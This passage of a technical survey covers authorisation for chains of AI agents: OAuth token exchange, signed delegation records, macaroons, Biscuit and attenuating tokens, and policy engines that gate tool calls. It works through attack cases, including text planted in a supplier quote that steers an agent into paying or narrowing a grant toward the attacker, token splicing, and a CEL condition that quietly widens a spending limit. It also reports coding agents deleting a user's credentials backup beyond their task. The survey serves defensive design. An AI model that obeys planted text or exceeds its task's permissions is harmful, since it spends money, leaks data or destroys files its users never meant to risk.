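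Mollema's attack is related to splicing because both involve a service accepting a token in a context where it does not belong. But the attack relied on Microsoft's internal tokens and a faulty interface, while splicing uses two mismatched tokens in a standard exchange. The attack shows how serious a missing context check can be, but it is not evidence that anyone has spliced a delegation chain.

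### What the server should check

The most direct remedy in the write-up is for the server to confirm that the actor is the party the previous agent was meant to delegate to. The optional may_act field could name that party in advance. Alternatively, each step could name its intended recipient, and the server would check that this recipient takes the next step. The write-up also suggests a signed receipt for each exchange, recording who delegated to whom, when, with what scope and through which server.

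For companies that run such systems now, the write-up recommends keeping a central record of delegations and checking each incoming chain against it. This would catch the hospital attack, because the record would contain no delegation from the clinical-notes agent to the report generator. The write-up also suggests a maximum depth of three to five agents, which would not catch the attack, because the false chain contains only two.

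A participant working on a related OAuth draft for AI agents agreed on the mailing list that the gap was real, but objected to naming every possible actor in advance. An agent often learns which other agents it needs only during a task. A complete list would also make tokens very large and prevent the system from substituting another trusted agent when one failed.

The reply proposed an extra step. When an agent finds that it needs help, it asks the authorisation server for a token meant for one particular helper. The server consults its policy, or asks the user if the risk is high, and writes the helper's name into the token's "audience" field, which states whom a token is for. At the exchange, the server then requires that

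audience of the subject token = subject of the actor token.

In the hospital example, the server would refuse the pair of Patel's token and the report generator's credential, because the token would name the clinical-notes agent, not the report generator, as its audience.

The write-up's author replied that this test can still fail. The clinical-notes agent could ask the server for a new token whose audience is the report generator. If the server issued it without checking whether the clinical-notes agent may delegate to the report generator, the names would match at the next exchange and the attack would succeed. The server therefore has to check this permission before it issues the new token. In the purchasing example, it would have to check that O's grant allows S one more delegation and that P is an acceptable recipient before issuing a token for P.

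The discussion also raised practical difficulties. Tokens don't have to contain an audience, and a token that names several agents weakens the test. A busy agent may run as many copies, so a token meant for "agent-x-service" may reach "agent-x-instance-47", and the server has to match both names to the same agent. Every delegation also needs a call to the server, which adds delay, and a server outage stops all delegation between agents.

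Even so, this looks like the best fix for a single company. It needs no new token format, existing agents can keep making the same requests, and the company already controls the server. It is less convincing between companies, because supplier A cannot see whether the company's server ran the check.

### Records that each agent signs

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new token field, delegation_chain, to accompany the act field. The new field lists the delegations from most recent to earliest. Each entry identifies who delegated to whom, when and with what limits, and contains the authorisation server's signature. Each step's scope must be the same as the previous step's or narrower, and a recipient can check this itself instead of seeing only the final scope.

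An entry can optionally include the delegating agent's signature as well. Having both signatures prevents the server from inventing a delegation by O and prevents O from later denying one it made. Liu and colleagues also let the server pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for example when an agent delegates to another for the first time or across company boundaries.

The extra signature does little against splicing. In the hospital attack, the attacker controls the clinical-notes agent, which can use its own genuine key to sign a delegation to the report generator. The report generator signs nothing, so it could appear in the record without taking part. The server's policy check or the user's approval would still have to stop the attack.

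Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, instead require a signature from the acting agent. Their proposal adds an agent to the chain only when it exchanges a token to call someone else, and in the "verified" versions the agent must sign a proof of that step. The attacker could not add the report generator using only a credential from a log, because the proof also requires the report generator's private key. Two agents under the attacker's control could still sign everything required of them.

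Each proof also contributes to a running commitment. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In outline, if *pᵢ* is the proof of step *i* and *H* is the hash function, the commitment after that step is

*cᵢ* = *H*(*cᵢ*₋₁, *pᵢ*).

Every commitment depends on all the earlier steps, so replacing O's step would change each commitment after it. The chain also keeps the same identifier throughout, which makes it harder to pass off a step from one task as part of another.

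Under Prasad and colleagues' proposal, a company can choose how much of the chain each recipient sees. A token can show all the actors, a selection of them, or only the current one. The company may not want supplier A to know how it organises its purchasing, so it could show only S. But then the supplier could not apply a rule such as "accept orders only if O was involved". The proposal also has simpler "declared" versions without the agents' signatures, in which the recipient relies on the server's account of the chain.

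*OAuth Actor Receipts* proposes signed evidence for each step as an optional addition to another token format. It explains that without this evidence, a recipient must trust that the latest issuer copied the chain faithfully. The procedure at the start of this section avoids this by giving the recipient every grant, but the recipient then has more to check and learns more about the sender's organisation.

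### From one company to another

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent at one organisation can obtain a token for a service at another. S would ask the company's authorisation server for a signed authorisation grant addressed to supplier A's authorisation server. The supplier's server would check the signature with the company's public key, apply its own policy and issue S an access token for the order system. In the document's examples, both the grant and the token last 60 seconds.

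The company's server should address the grant to only one recipient. If the grant named several, supplier A's server could present the same grant to supplier B's. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also recommend checking that S is entitled to use the token it presents for exchange. Otherwise, somebody who stole a token inside the company could use it to get access at the supplier.

Either server may change the information it passes on. It may replace a user's name with the one the other organisation uses, or remove details the recipient does not need. For instance, a bank could tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. The server must check that the requested permissions don't exceed those in the original token, but the document does not define a format for the information the server passes on.

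Identity chaining therefore gets S's request across the company boundary, but it does not give the supplier a verifiable history of how S got its authority. Liu and colleagues suggest putting their delegation_chain field in the signed grant to provide one. The two organisations must still agree in advance to trust each other's servers, the requirement Prakash criticised. Agreeing in advance is manageable for a company and its regular suppliers, but harder in an open market where agents deal with strangers.

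The three documents are at very different stages. An individual Internet-Draft is a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, not a standard. The identity chaining document has working-group backing and has passed the IETF's wider review.

| Document | Who signs | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The authorisation server signs each step, and the delegating agent may sign too | Individual draft, first version, 6 June 2026; expiry date 8 December 2026 |
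| Prasad and colleagues | The server signs the token, and in verified versions each acting agent signs its step | Individual draft, version 01, 15 June 2026; expiry date 17 December 2026 |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | The first organisation's server signs the grant to the second | Working-group draft, version 17, July 2026; in the RFC Editor's queue as of 21 August 2026, for publication as a Proposed Standard |

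Identity chaining also has working software. The IETF's record of the draft lists implementations by Okta and Auth0 and in Keycloak, an open-source identity server. A company that wants to connect its agents to a supplier's systems can start with one of these, whereas the two proposals for signed histories may still change or lapse.

### After an incident

Signed histories are most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose supplier A delivers 900 euros' worth of office chairs and the company says it never ordered them. If O and S signed their steps, an investigator can confirm that O's key authorised S and that S's key authorised the order. Neither the company nor the supplier has to rely on the other's log. The investigator can also find the other agents that got their authority through S and examine what they did.

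Prasad and colleagues include an optional acknowledgement in which a recipient signs that it accepted responsibility for a particular step. This matters in disputes over whether work was handed over. Without it, S's signature could show that S sent P a task, but P could claim it never arrived.

A record of who granted what to whom doesn't include what the agents produced. In the earlier prompt-injection example, S's summary passed on a sentence planted in supplier A's quote, and O made the payment. A record of the grants alone would lead an investigator to O. To trace the payment back to the planted sentence, the investigator also needs the summary and the quote.

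Agents could sign a record of each output for this purpose. S's record would contain a hash of the summary, hashes of the documents it used, and a reference to the grant it was working under. O's record of the payment would contain the hash of S's summary. The investigator could then follow the records from the payment to the summary and from the summary to the quote, and confirm at each step that nobody had altered the text since it was recorded. The investigator could also search other records for the quote's hash to find which other agents had read it and might have acted on it.

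Such a record proves that S's key signed the summary, but not that the summary was accurate. The list of inputs is also only as reliable as whatever compiled it. If the language model writes the list, it may leave out a document, and injected text may cause it to do so. It is safer for the software around the model to record each document as the model reads it. This is consistent with NIST's tenet that an agent should not be able to alter its own log.

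Somebody also has to keep the evidence, because a hash cannot be turned back into a document. If the company deletes the quote, the investigator can confirm that S used some document but cannot read the sentence that caused the payment. Prasad and colleagues warn that their verified versions depend on keeping the proofs, and they leave signed attestations of results to future work. Their proposal also uses separate tokens for parallel work, so if S had brought in several agents at once, the investigator would have to collect all their tokens to see the whole task.

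## Keeping each grant within the scope of the one above it

S could sign a grant that lets P spend 50,000 euros with any supplier, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. The supplier's system must therefore also check that each grant permits no more than the one above it. This is easy for amounts and times but much harder for file paths and conditions written in words. Some designers have limited what a grant can express to keep the check reliable.

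### An order on scopes

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, treats a scope as the set of all requests that a grant permits. A request here is a tool, such as "place order", together with its arguments, such as the supplier and the amount. If *C*(*g*) is the set of requests that grant *g* permits, every grant below the first has to satisfy

*C*(*gᵢ*) ⊆ *C*(*gᵢ*₋₁).

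A verifier cannot list these sets, because even a simple limit permits a huge number of different requests. It compares the terms of the two grants instead. Let *a* be the set of actions in the parent grant, *u* the set of suppliers, *m* the limit and *t* the expiry time, and let *a*′, *u*′, *m*′ and *t*′ be the same terms in the child grant. The child is no wider than the parent if

*a*′ ⊆ *a*, *u*′ ⊆ *u*, *m*′ ≤ *m* and *t*′ ≤ *t*.

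All four conditions must hold. A grant with a lower limit and an extra supplier is neither narrower nor wider than the original, so S may not issue it. The order is transitive: if P's grant lies within S's and S's lies within O's, then P's lies within O's. The verifier therefore only has to compare each grant with the one directly above it.

For some terms, such as minimums and lists of exclusions, a higher number or a longer list makes a grant narrower. If O's grant excluded suppliers C and D, a grant to S that excluded only C would be wider, even though its list is shorter.

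### Rejecting a grant or trimming it

Suppose S now offers P the following grant.

| | S's own scope | S's offer to P | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read quotes, place orders | place orders, pay | place orders |
| Suppliers | A and B | B and D | B |
| Limit | 4,000 euros | 3,000 euros | 3,000 euros |
| Expiry | 15:00 | 16:00 | 15:00 |

The offer exceeds S's own permissions in three ways: S may not pay, may not use supplier D, and loses its permissions at 15:00. One response is to reject the grant, which gives P no permissions. The other is to compute the intersection of the two scopes, which keeps the actions and suppliers they share, the lower of the two limits, and the earlier expiry.

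Rejection and intersection both prevent P from getting more permission than S holds, but they handle S's mistake differently. With rejection, the work stops and somebody has to find out why S tried to pass on permission to pay. With intersection, P starts work and may place an order before discovering that it cannot pay for it. P also ends up with a grant that nobody chose, because it can now spend all 3,000 euros at supplier B when S may have expected most of the money to go to supplier D.

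Intersection also hides attacks unless the software logs what it removes. If text planted in a quote persuaded S to offer permission to pay, rejecting the grant would leave a trace of the attempt, whereas trimming it would produce a grant that looks like any other.

If S had offered only supplier D, the intersection would be empty, and software that reads an empty list as "no restriction" would let P order from any supplier. The drafts treat empty lists and sets differently. In Niyikiza's format, a tool with an empty set of constraints accepts any arguments, while in Asor's (2026) *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, an empty list of permitted operations permits nothing.

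Asor uses both responses. The issuing software limits the child's scope to the intersection of the parent's scope and the request, and the verifier later rejects any chain in which a child's scope is wider than its parent's. This seems the right division, provided the issuing software also reports to S which terms it cut, so that S can decide whether the remainder is still worth granting. If a grant still has excess scope when it reaches supplier A, either somebody's software skipped the check or somebody is trying to get around it, and in both cases A should reject the grant rather than trim it.

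### Macaroons

In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash that combines a secret key and a message into a short tag nobody can compute without the key.

The service that issues a macaroon picks a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*, and computes the first tag. Each condition added later, called a caveat, produces a new tag with the previous tag as its key:

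*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*tᵢ* = HMAC(*tᵢ*₋₁, *cᵢ*)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats *c*₁ to *cₘ*, and only the latest tag, *tₘ*. Its holder can add another caveat, because that requires only *tₘ*. Removing the last caveat would require *tₘ*₋₁, which the holder does not have and cannot work out from *tₘ*. To verify the macaroon, the service recomputes every tag, starting from *k*, and compares the last one with the tag in the macaroon. It then tests the request against every caveat.

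A request must satisfy all the caveats, so the permitted set is always their intersection, and no one has to compare one caveat with another. If S's macaroon contains the caveat "supplier is A or B" and S adds "supplier is B or D", P can order only from B. Listing D has no effect, and S gets no warning of this.

A verifier needs *k* to recompute the tags, but anyone with *k* can also compute *t*₀ and issue a new macaroon with no caveats. If the finance service gave supplier A its key, the supplier could write itself an order for 10,000 euros, and an investigator could not tell whether the company or the supplier had created it. The finance service could share a different key with each supplier. That would stop one supplier from forging orders to another, but each could still forge orders to itself. The finance service could instead keep the key and check every macaroon itself, but then it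 would have to be online for every order.

Macaroons therefore suit services that check only the tokens they issue. Prakash calls them lightweight and well studied for that purpose, but objects that caveats are simple key-value conditions that cannot express time or budget limits. That seems wrong as a criticism of the design, because Niyikiza describes caveats as free-form conditions that the target service evaluates. A service can accept "before 15:00" as a caveat if its software can interpret the phrase.

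According to Prakash, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens" that build on macaroons and let one agent pass narrower permissions to another. He calls it a position paper, with no protocol or software to test. If the tokens keep macaroons' keyed hashes, they will have the same problem between companies.

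### Biscuit

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A token starts with an authority block, which the root issuer signs, and each holder can append a block with further restrictions. Each block names the key that must sign the next one, as the grants in the purchasing example do. If *bᵢ* is a block's content, *skᵢ* the private key that signs it and *pkᵢ*₊₁ the public key for the next block, its signature is

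*σᵢ* = Sign(*skᵢ*, (*bᵢ*, *pkᵢ*₊₁)).

The token also contains the private key for the next block, so its holder can append that block. The holder then passes on the extended token with a new private key in place of the old one. As with macaroons, the recipient cannot remove the last block, because they lack the key needed to continue from the previous block. Supplier A can check the whole chain with the finance service's public key but cannot use that key to forge anything.

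Biscuit writes restrictions in a version of Datalog, a language of facts and logical rules. O's block for S could contain these checks:

`check if supplier($s), ["A","B"].contains($s);`

`check if amount($a), $a <= 4000;`

For an order of 1,200 euros from supplier B, the verifier supplies the facts `supplier("B")` and `amount(1200)`, and both checks pass. The checks in every block must pass, so Biscuit also enforces attenuation by intersection.

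Datalog can express rules that a list of limits cannot, such as one that allows a tool only if the delegating agent belongs to an internal group. But the verifier has to run a logic engine on rules that other parties wrote, so a hostile agent could append rules that take a very long time to evaluate.

### AIP's tokens and test results

AIP, the protocol Prakash published in March 2026, uses Biscuit for chains of two or more steps and a simpler signed token for a single step. In a chain, the authority block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth. Each delegation block names the delegating and receiving agents, narrows those terms and includes a reason. The last agent may add a completion block with the cost and a hash of its result, though by default the block records only what that agent claims.

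Prakash defines three levels of policy to limit the danger from hostile rules. The simplest generates four fixed checks, for tools, budget, depth and time, so users do not have to write Datalog. The most advanced allows the full language but stops evaluation after 1,000 iterations.

Prakash measured speed on an Apple M3 Max laptop chip. Verifying a single-step token took 0.049 milliseconds on average in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Chained tokens grew by 340–380 bytes per step, and a chain with five delegations took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs in which an orchestrator delegated to another agent, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2,749. The language model took almost all the rest, so the time spent on cryptography is a poor reason to skip these checks.

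He also ran six scripted attacks 100 times each. The attacks used a tool outside the grant, delegated beyond the maximum depth, presented an expired token, had the token checked against the wrong key, left the reason for a delegation empty, and altered a character in a token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the attacks but missed the excessive depth and the empty reason, because it has no field for either. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, since a format that added both fields could run the same checks.

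The author designed the protocol, chose the attacks and ran them on his own software. All six attacks break rules that AIP explicitly checks. Repeating a script 100 times adds little evidence when the code gives the same answer each time. The results are decent evidence that the software implements those rules, but they don't show how AIP would fare against an attacker who looks for gaps in the rules.

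The tested attacks did not include stolen keys, replay of an unexpired token, colluding agents, or misuse of a permitted tool, and Prakash acknowledges that AIP does not prevent any of these. He also tested on one machine, without production traffic, and left a comparison with OAuth 2.1 for later. The check for an empty reason is particularly weak, since an agent could pass it by writing "x".

Prakash calls the protection against wider scopes a cryptographic guarantee, but the signatures guarantee only that nobody has removed or changed a check. Keeping an order within scope also depends on the verifier running the checks correctly, which his threat model assumes.

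### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza, of the company Tenuo, proposes Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs) to avoid the logic engine. An AAT lists the tools an agent may use and puts a typed constraint on each argument. For every type, Niyikiza defines how to test a value and how to decide whether one constraint is narrower than another, so any two correct verifiers should reach the same answer.

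| Constraint type | Example in S's token | Acceptable in P's token |
|---|---|---|
| exact | supplier is B | supplier is B |
| range | amount at most 4,000 | amount at most 3,000, or exactly 2,500 |
| one_of | supplier is A or B | supplier is B |
| not_one_of | any supplier except C | any supplier except C and D |
| contains | approvals include finance | approvals include finance and legal |
| subset | items only from bearings and bolts | items only from bearings |
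| wildcard | any delivery address | the Lyon warehouse only |

Two more types combine conditions. With "all", every condition must hold, so a child may add conditions but not remove them. With "any", one condition is enough, so a child may remove alternatives but not add them.

S can create P's token offline. It selects some of its own tools, chooses constraints at least as narrow as its own, sets an expiry no later than its own, and raises the depth counter by one. It then adds P's public key and a hash of its own token, and signs the result. The hash ties P's token to the specific token S used, which matters if S holds several similar tokens for different tasks.

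Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, a request must include every argument the token lists and no others. A child token must therefore keep the same list. If S's token constrained only the supplier and the amount, S could not add a limit on the delivery address for P, because a request with an address would fall outside S's own scope. The finance service would have had to include the address from the start, with a wildcard to allow any value. Whoever writes the first grant therefore has to anticipate which arguments later agents might need to restrict.

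The comparison rules also reject some harmless grants. Suppose S's token allows any supplier except C, and S wants to let P order only from A. S's token permits A, but Niyikiza's rules don't allow an exact value to replace a list of exclusions, so the supplier's system would reject P's token. This errs on the side of caution. It also gives companies a reason to list permitted suppliers at the top of a chain, since lists of permitted values are much easier to narrow than lists of forbidden ones.

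In June, Neil Madden asked on the OAuth mailing list what would stop P from presenting S's wider AAT. S's token remains valid after S creates P's, and P receives it as part of the chain. With macaroons, adding a caveat removes the previous tag, so the recipient cannot go back to the wider version. Niki Niyikiza replied that every AAT is tied to its holder's key, so P would also need S's private key to use S's token. Niyikiza says the parent token stays valid by design, because an orchestrator often creates several narrower tokens and keeps working itself.

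The reply solves the replay problem as long as S keeps its key safe. If the key leaks, the thief gets all of S's permissions, not just those S passed to P. Niyikiza concedes that AATs lack this property of macaroons. But a supplier can check an AAT without holding a secret that would let it forge one, which matters more between companies.

In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza notes that a misdirected agent can obey every rule and still narrow constraints in a way that helps an attacker. For instance, text planted in supplier B's quote could persuade S to give P a grant for supplier B only. P's scope would be smaller than S's, but B would get the whole order.

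The March version also says that the comparison rules are new and their formal verification is still in progress, while the signatures and hashes use well-tested methods. A mistake in the comparison rules would undermine everything else, so they deserve the most outside review.

### Asor's and Hassan's drafts

Asor's proposal is close to Niyikiza's and is meant to converge with it. It names permissions with dotted words such as "orders.place" and lists numerical and other limits separately. A child must repeat every limit in its parent's grant, at the same value or tighter, because leaving one out would remove that limit.

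*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) is more restrictive. Permissions are plain strings, and a child grant may contain only strings that match its parent's byte for byte. In Hassan's example, a person asks an assistant to arrange a car rental, and the assistant brings in another company's booking agent. The person grants the assistant "booking:read", "booking:create" and "payment:authorize". The assistant passes on only the first two, so the rental service will accept a booking from the booking agent but not a payment.

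Hassan also includes conditions about the person or account behind the request, such as how long a credential must have existed. In the example, the person's grant requires at least 90 days, and the assistant raises this to 180, which is allowed because it is stricter. If the assistant had lowered it to 30, the rental service would have had to reject the whole chain. Durations may be in days or years but not months, because months vary in length and two verifiers could disagree about which duration is longer.

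| | Niyikiza | Asor | Hassan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | tools with limits on each argument | dotted names, with separate limits | plain strings |
| Wildcards | for an argument's value | only as the last part of a name | none |
| Spending limit | a range | a maximum for a named quantity | no type for amounts |
| Standing | individual draft, June 2026 | individual draft, September 2026 | individual draft, August 2026 |

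Exact strings leave the least room for disagreement, but they would not work for the purchasing example. O could invent a string such as "order-up-to-4000", but S could not narrow it to "order-up-to-3000", because a verifier would treat the two strings as unrelated. Asor's or Niyikiza's format fits purchasing better. Hassan's would suit a service with a short, fixed list of operations.

### Where scopes are hard to compare

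File paths cause trouble because a short pattern can have two plausible meanings. In Niyikiza's March version, an asterisk matched any text without a slash, so `/data/*` covered `/data/q3.pdf` but no files in the folder `/data/reports/`. Yet the comparison rules counted `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*` because it begins with the same text and is longer. Together, the two rules would have let a child token open files that its parent could not.

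The verifier would not have detected this error, because after comparing the tokens it tested the request only against the last one. Testing the request against every grant in the chain, as macaroons and Biscuit do, would have caught it. The extra checks add little work and are worth adding to designs that compare scopes.

The June version removed patterns from the core types and corrected an example of a folder constraint. In the March version, a permitted path only had to begin with the folder's name, so a grant for `/data` would also have covered `/database/payroll`. The corrected example compares whole folder names. Asor avoids the same problem with wildcards by keeping the dot, so "crm.*" covers "crm.read" but not "crmx.read". But Asor also has a plain "prefix" constraint for values, and an issuer who writes `/data` there also permits `/database/payroll`.

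Expressions in a programming language are riskier still. The March version allowed conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and Niyikiza used one to show how an attacker could widen a grant while appearing to add to it. The parent condition is `amount < 10000`, and the child's is

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`.

The child's condition begins with the parent's, so a simple prefix check would accept it. But CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so meeting the part after "or" is enough, and the limit rises a hundredfold. To prevent this, Niyikiza required brackets around every added clause. The June version also removed CEL from the core types.

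A verifier cannot reliably tell whether one free-text grant is narrower than another. O might give S a grant "to keep the Lyon plant supplied", and S might give P one "to buy bearings for urgent repairs". A person would probably call the second narrower, but no fixed procedure can confirm it. The verifier could require S to copy O's wording exactly, but then S couldn't narrow the grant. It could also use a language model to compare the two texts, but the result might change between runs, and an attacker could write text to influence it. AIP requires a free-text reason for each delegation, and the verifier checks only that the reason exists. Such a note can help an investigator afterwards, but any limit that software must enforce has to be written in a form that software can compare.

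Even a correct comparison fails if two services understand the same words differently. Let *I*ᵥ(*s*) be the set of requests that service *v* accepts under scope *s*. For a child scope *s*′ and a parent scope *s*, attenuation requires

*I*ᵥ(*s*′) ⊆ *I*ᵥ(*s*) for every service *v* that accepts the grant.

The company can compare *s*′ with *s*, but it does not control how each supplier interprets them. A limit of "4000" with no currency might mean euros to supplier A and pounds to supplier B. Supplier A might take "place orders" to cover a single purchase, while B might also let the holder set up a monthly order that continues after the grant expires. For a similar reason, Asor and Hassan both reject data that contains the same field twice. If a grant stated a limit of 3,000 and then one of 30,000, one program might use the first value and another the last.

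For example, Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts both use a field called "del_max_depth" and propose registering that name for general use, but they define it differently. A value of 2 allows two delegations after the first token in Niyikiza's draft, but only one in Asor's, where it limits the whole chain to two tokens. The finance service's grant to O, which allows two further delegations, would need a value of 2 in Niyikiza's format and 3 in Asor's. If a verifier applied Niyikiza's rule to a token written for Asor's, O, S and P could bring in one more agent than the finance service had allowed.

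## Matching permissions to the task and checking their use

Suppose O brings in two more agents, T and U, to work alongside S, and gives each of the three a limit of 4,000 euros. The attenuation check compares each grant only with the one above it, not with O's other grants. Each limit is well below the 10,000 euros that the finance service allowed O, so every check on every chain succeeds, even though the three agents can together spend 12,000 euros.

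A valid grant may also be wider than the task needs. If S only has to buy from supplier A, permission to order from B adds risk without any benefit. Or the holder may use a permission for something nobody asked for. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files. Three of the four also deleted a backup of the user's credentials, which their access allowed them to do.

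Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. S has to read supplier A's confidential quote and write to supplier B. With both permissions, it can tell B what price to beat.

### How a policy engine decides

Suppose S is about to message supplier B. Its model produces a structured call that names the tool, the recipient and the text. A gateway called the enforcement point sits between the agent and the outside world. It intercepts the call and passes it to the decision point, which also receives the stored session state, including the grants in S's chain, the money spent so far and the actions the agents have already taken. The decision point applies the company's written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". The gateway then forwards or blocks the call and updates the session state.

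*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a small version for Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi notifies the added software before running each tool call, and the software can return "block", which cancels the call and sends the model the reason.

The company could instead write "never tell one supplier another's price" in S's prompt. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a model can ignore such an instruction and that injected text can override it. With a gateway, the model can still produce any text, but a blocked call never reaches the supplier. The session state must also stay outside the model, because if S's model kept the record of its own actions, injected text could make it act as if it had never read A's quote.

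This works only if every route to the outside passes through the gateway. If S also has a command line and supplier B's login, it can write to B directly. A company's agent software may not make these checks either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 primary sources and identified two main gaps: enforcement at run time, and limits on what permitted actions may add up to ("aggregation bounds").

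### Choosing permissions for a task

A policy engine enforces whatever scope somebody chose. The usual norm is least privilege, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies to every task an agent passes on. Permissions that services define in advance are often too broad to meet this norm. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", which no fixed scope covers exactly because the amount depends on the balance. The paper proposes that servers treat the user's task itself as the authorisation and permit only what it requires. In a delegation chain, though, P's task description comes from S's model, so a server that trusted the description would be trusting S's judgement.

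El Helou and colleagues (2025) proposed that a trusted proxy use a language model to judge whether the permissions an agent requests match the user's original query. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) call the results promising but object that calling a model for every tool request is slow and expensive.

MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the agent's plan. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that it ranks OAuth scopes by which contain which, then settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In its simplest form, such a program looks for a set of scopes *G* that solves

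minimise Σ *c*(*s*) over all *s* in *G*, where *G* covers every operation in the plan.

Here *c*(*s*) is a cost that somebody has assigned to scope *s*, higher for more dangerous scopes.

The costs matter because more than one permission can qualify as "least privilege". To read supplier A's quote, S could use permission to read all of A's documents or permission to read every supplier's quotes. Either is enough and neither contains the other, so the choice depends only on the assigned costs. The plan matters just as much, because an agent that plans to download every quote will get permission to do so, even if one quote would have been enough.

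CAPMAS uses a text encoder, a small model that turns text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The company's identity service encodes the description of every permission in advance. When a user's query arrives, the service encodes it too and grants up to *k* of the user's permissions, starting with the one closest in meaning to the query. It stops early if the similarity drops sharply from one permission to the next, then puts the selected permissions in a macaroon.

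Veski and colleagues tested this on synthetic tasks with 1,217 possible permissions, where no task needed more than three.

| Maximum number granted (*k*) | Tasks that got everything they needed | Granted permissions that the task did not need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

At a maximum of 10, about one task in eleven still lacked a permission it needed, while three quarters of the permissions granted were unnecessary. Veski and colleagues also report that CAPMAS reduced unnecessary permissions by 99.5%, but that is compared with giving agents everything the user may do, which is an easy standard to beat. CAPMAS also did much better than a language model choosing from the same permissions, which found the complete set for only 37.4% of tasks and nothing useful for 53.0%.

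Administrators will be tempted to raise *k* because a missing permission stops the work at once, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Veski and colleagues expect agents further down the chain to remove the unnecessary permissions, which assumes that agents are good at this.

### How much agents grant to other agents

The few direct measurements suggest that they are not. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers in 41 synthetic office and research scenarios. The manager could read only text and part of the workspace, so it had to create other agents and choose the tools and files for each. Every manager could delegate to the same set of models.

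On average, every manager's agents opened less than half of the files they could access. The share was 49.2% for the best model, between 36.6% and 47.5% for ten others, and 11.7% for the weakest. The managers were better at choosing which tools to grant. For all but the weakest, agents used 67% to 80% of the types of tool they received. Those eleven managers also almost always obeyed a simpler rule, that an agent with a read-only job should get no tool that changes files. Models seem much better at following a clear prohibition than at judging how much access is enough.

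These scores compare the files granted with the files opened, which may differ from the files needed. A manager would get a perfect score if its agent opened every file it was granted, even needlessly, and a lower score if the agent stopped searching a folder once it found the answer. Xiong and colleagues also ran each model only once. Still, they found that the extra access did not help managers complete more tasks, so most of it was probably unnecessary.

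Other studies look at the tools agents choose for themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary over 30% of the time. This suggests that agents might also give other agents too many privileges, but an agent that picks too powerful a tool for itself may not make the same mistake when choosing tools for another.

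Training can reduce excess permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used "skills", written instructions that tell agents how to do a type of job. A model turned each skill into a task with a step-by-step procedure that listed the tools and files for each step. It then carried out the task, delegating steps with those permissions. A judge model discarded about a third of the 4,413 recorded runs. The training examples left out the procedures, so the trained model had to work out the permissions from the task alone.

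On the test by Xiong and colleagues, training raised the file score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 35.4% to 59.5% and its tool score from 59.9% to 73.3%. The trained model also completed 56.6% of tasks, up from 45.0%. Training the same model on either of two public datasets about collaboration and tool use lowered both permission scores, so teaching agents to work together can apparently make them less careful with access.

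Even the trained model's agents left about 40% of their files unopened, so the company still needs a limit that the delegating agent cannot exceed. In the design from *Authority Is Not a String*, the delegating agent proposes the other agent's permissions, and the surrounding software keeps them within a limit for the whole task. The software sets that limit before the agent reads any files or tool output, so text planted in a quote cannot raise it.

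### Forbidden combinations

Muruaga, an independent researcher, published Bounded Agents in August 2026 to deal with actions that are harmful only in combination. A scope in his design has four parts:

(*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

*R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action and *D* the permitted classes of data, such as "confidential". *X* is a list of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When O delegates to S, the infrastructure combines O's scope with the scope set for S's role:

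(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The permissions can only shrink, and the list of forbidden pairs can only grow. To protect supplier A's price, the company would add the pair "read a confidential quote" and "message a supplier" to *X*. Once either has happened, the engine refuses the other. The history covers the whole chain, so S cannot get around the rule by reading the quote and having P send the message.

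Some attacks need more steps. For example, an agent might read a confidential document, copy it into an ordinary file and then send the file to a colleague's account. Muruaga therefore also lets forbidden sequences include three or more action types, and the engine detects these sequences even if other actions come in between.

The engine admits an action only if it passes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
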